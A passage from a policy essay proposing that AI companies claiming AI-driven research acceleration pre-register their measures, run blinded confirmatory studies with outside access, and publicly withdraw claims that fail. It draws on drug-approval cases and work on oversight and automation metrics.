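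On present evidence, it is easy to justify cheap, reversible precautions such as outside evaluators and regular reporting. The case for a long halt depends much more on how dangerous one expects faster progress to be. Koyejo allows for this kind of compromise, suggesting that regulators who lack strong evidence rely on controls that keep a system's use reversible.

In medicine, decisions meant to be temporary can last for years. Sarepta's drug eteplirsen has been on sale since 2016 without a confirmed benefit. A restriction based on a capability index could last just as long unless someone is required to confirm that the acceleration was real.

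### A confirmatory duty for AI

First, before reporting an acceleration, the company would have to fix and publish the version of the index, the models it will include, the baseline period, the method of analysis and the outcome it will use to confirm the result. If it could choose afterwards among assumptions like those METR tried, it could report either almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling. Sarepta similarly got a better P value by changing which boys it excluded.

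It would then need outcomes to measure. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation, its effects on progress and how well people oversee it. These five bear most directly on an acceleration claim:

| Measure | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Faster progress, if it falls more quickly than before | Relies on benchmarks and doesn't identify the cause |
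| Research tasks done by people, by AI and by both together | How much AI adds to what people can do | Expensive, and results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing the work to directing and checking AI | Time spent is a poor guide to output |
| Defects in AI-produced code and analyses | How much of the extra output is unusable | Companies may define defects differently |
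| Share of computing power used to run AI for research | How heavily researchers rely on AI | Changes with prices, efficiency and demand from customers |

Most of these measure how much work AI does, not how fast research moves. Chan and colleagues note that a company could automate almost everything and still have to wait for people to set the direction. If AI then took over that last step, progress could speed up dramatically while the measures hardly changed. The computing power needed to reach a given performance comes closest to measuring the outcome, but it relies on benchmark scores, so it can't independently confirm an index.

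A confirmatory study would therefore also need a list of real research projects, drawn up in advance. The company could randomly assign them to teams with the newest model or an older one, and experts who don't know which team did what could judge the results. Using AI models as judges would be cheaper but risky. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a judge was three percentage points less likely to recognise good work when it came from the new system, which turned a real gain of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25. Epoch AI points out that the most important AI research happens inside the companies and takes a lot of computing power, so only they could run such a study at a realistic scale.

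Outsiders would need access to the data for the same reason. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. The company also published figures on the share of its AI research done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. These figures are useful, but none measures how much good research results.

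Giving outsiders access is also not enough to inform the public, because a company can keep them from publishing what they find, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an acceleration at a single company, so at least one outside body should see each company's figures.

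The checking also has to continue after the first success. Schultzberg points out that once a company relies on scores to make decisions, it stops measuring the outcomes of the changes it approves, so it can't notice if the scores become less reliable. Schultzberg proposes picking some of those changes at random and measuring their outcomes anyway. An AI company could do the same with model upgrades, including those whose scores suggest little effect. This would help detect proxy drift and any acceleration the index had missed.

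Finally, the company would need a rule for retracting its claim. Suppose it reports that AI has doubled the speed of its research and promises to measure research output within six months against a minimum speedup of 1.5. If the whole 95% interval for the speedup is above 1.5, the study confirms a substantial acceleration, though not necessarily a doubling. If the whole interval is below 1.5, the company withdraws the claim as publicly as it made it, and governments review any restrictions that depended on it. If the interval includes 1.5, the claim stays provisional for one more study and then lapses. A company that denies any substantial acceleration should accept the same test and withdraw its denial if the whole interval is above 1.5.

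A lapsed claim may still be true, but the company could no longer rely on it the way Biogen relied on aducanumab's approval until it abandoned the confirmatory trial.
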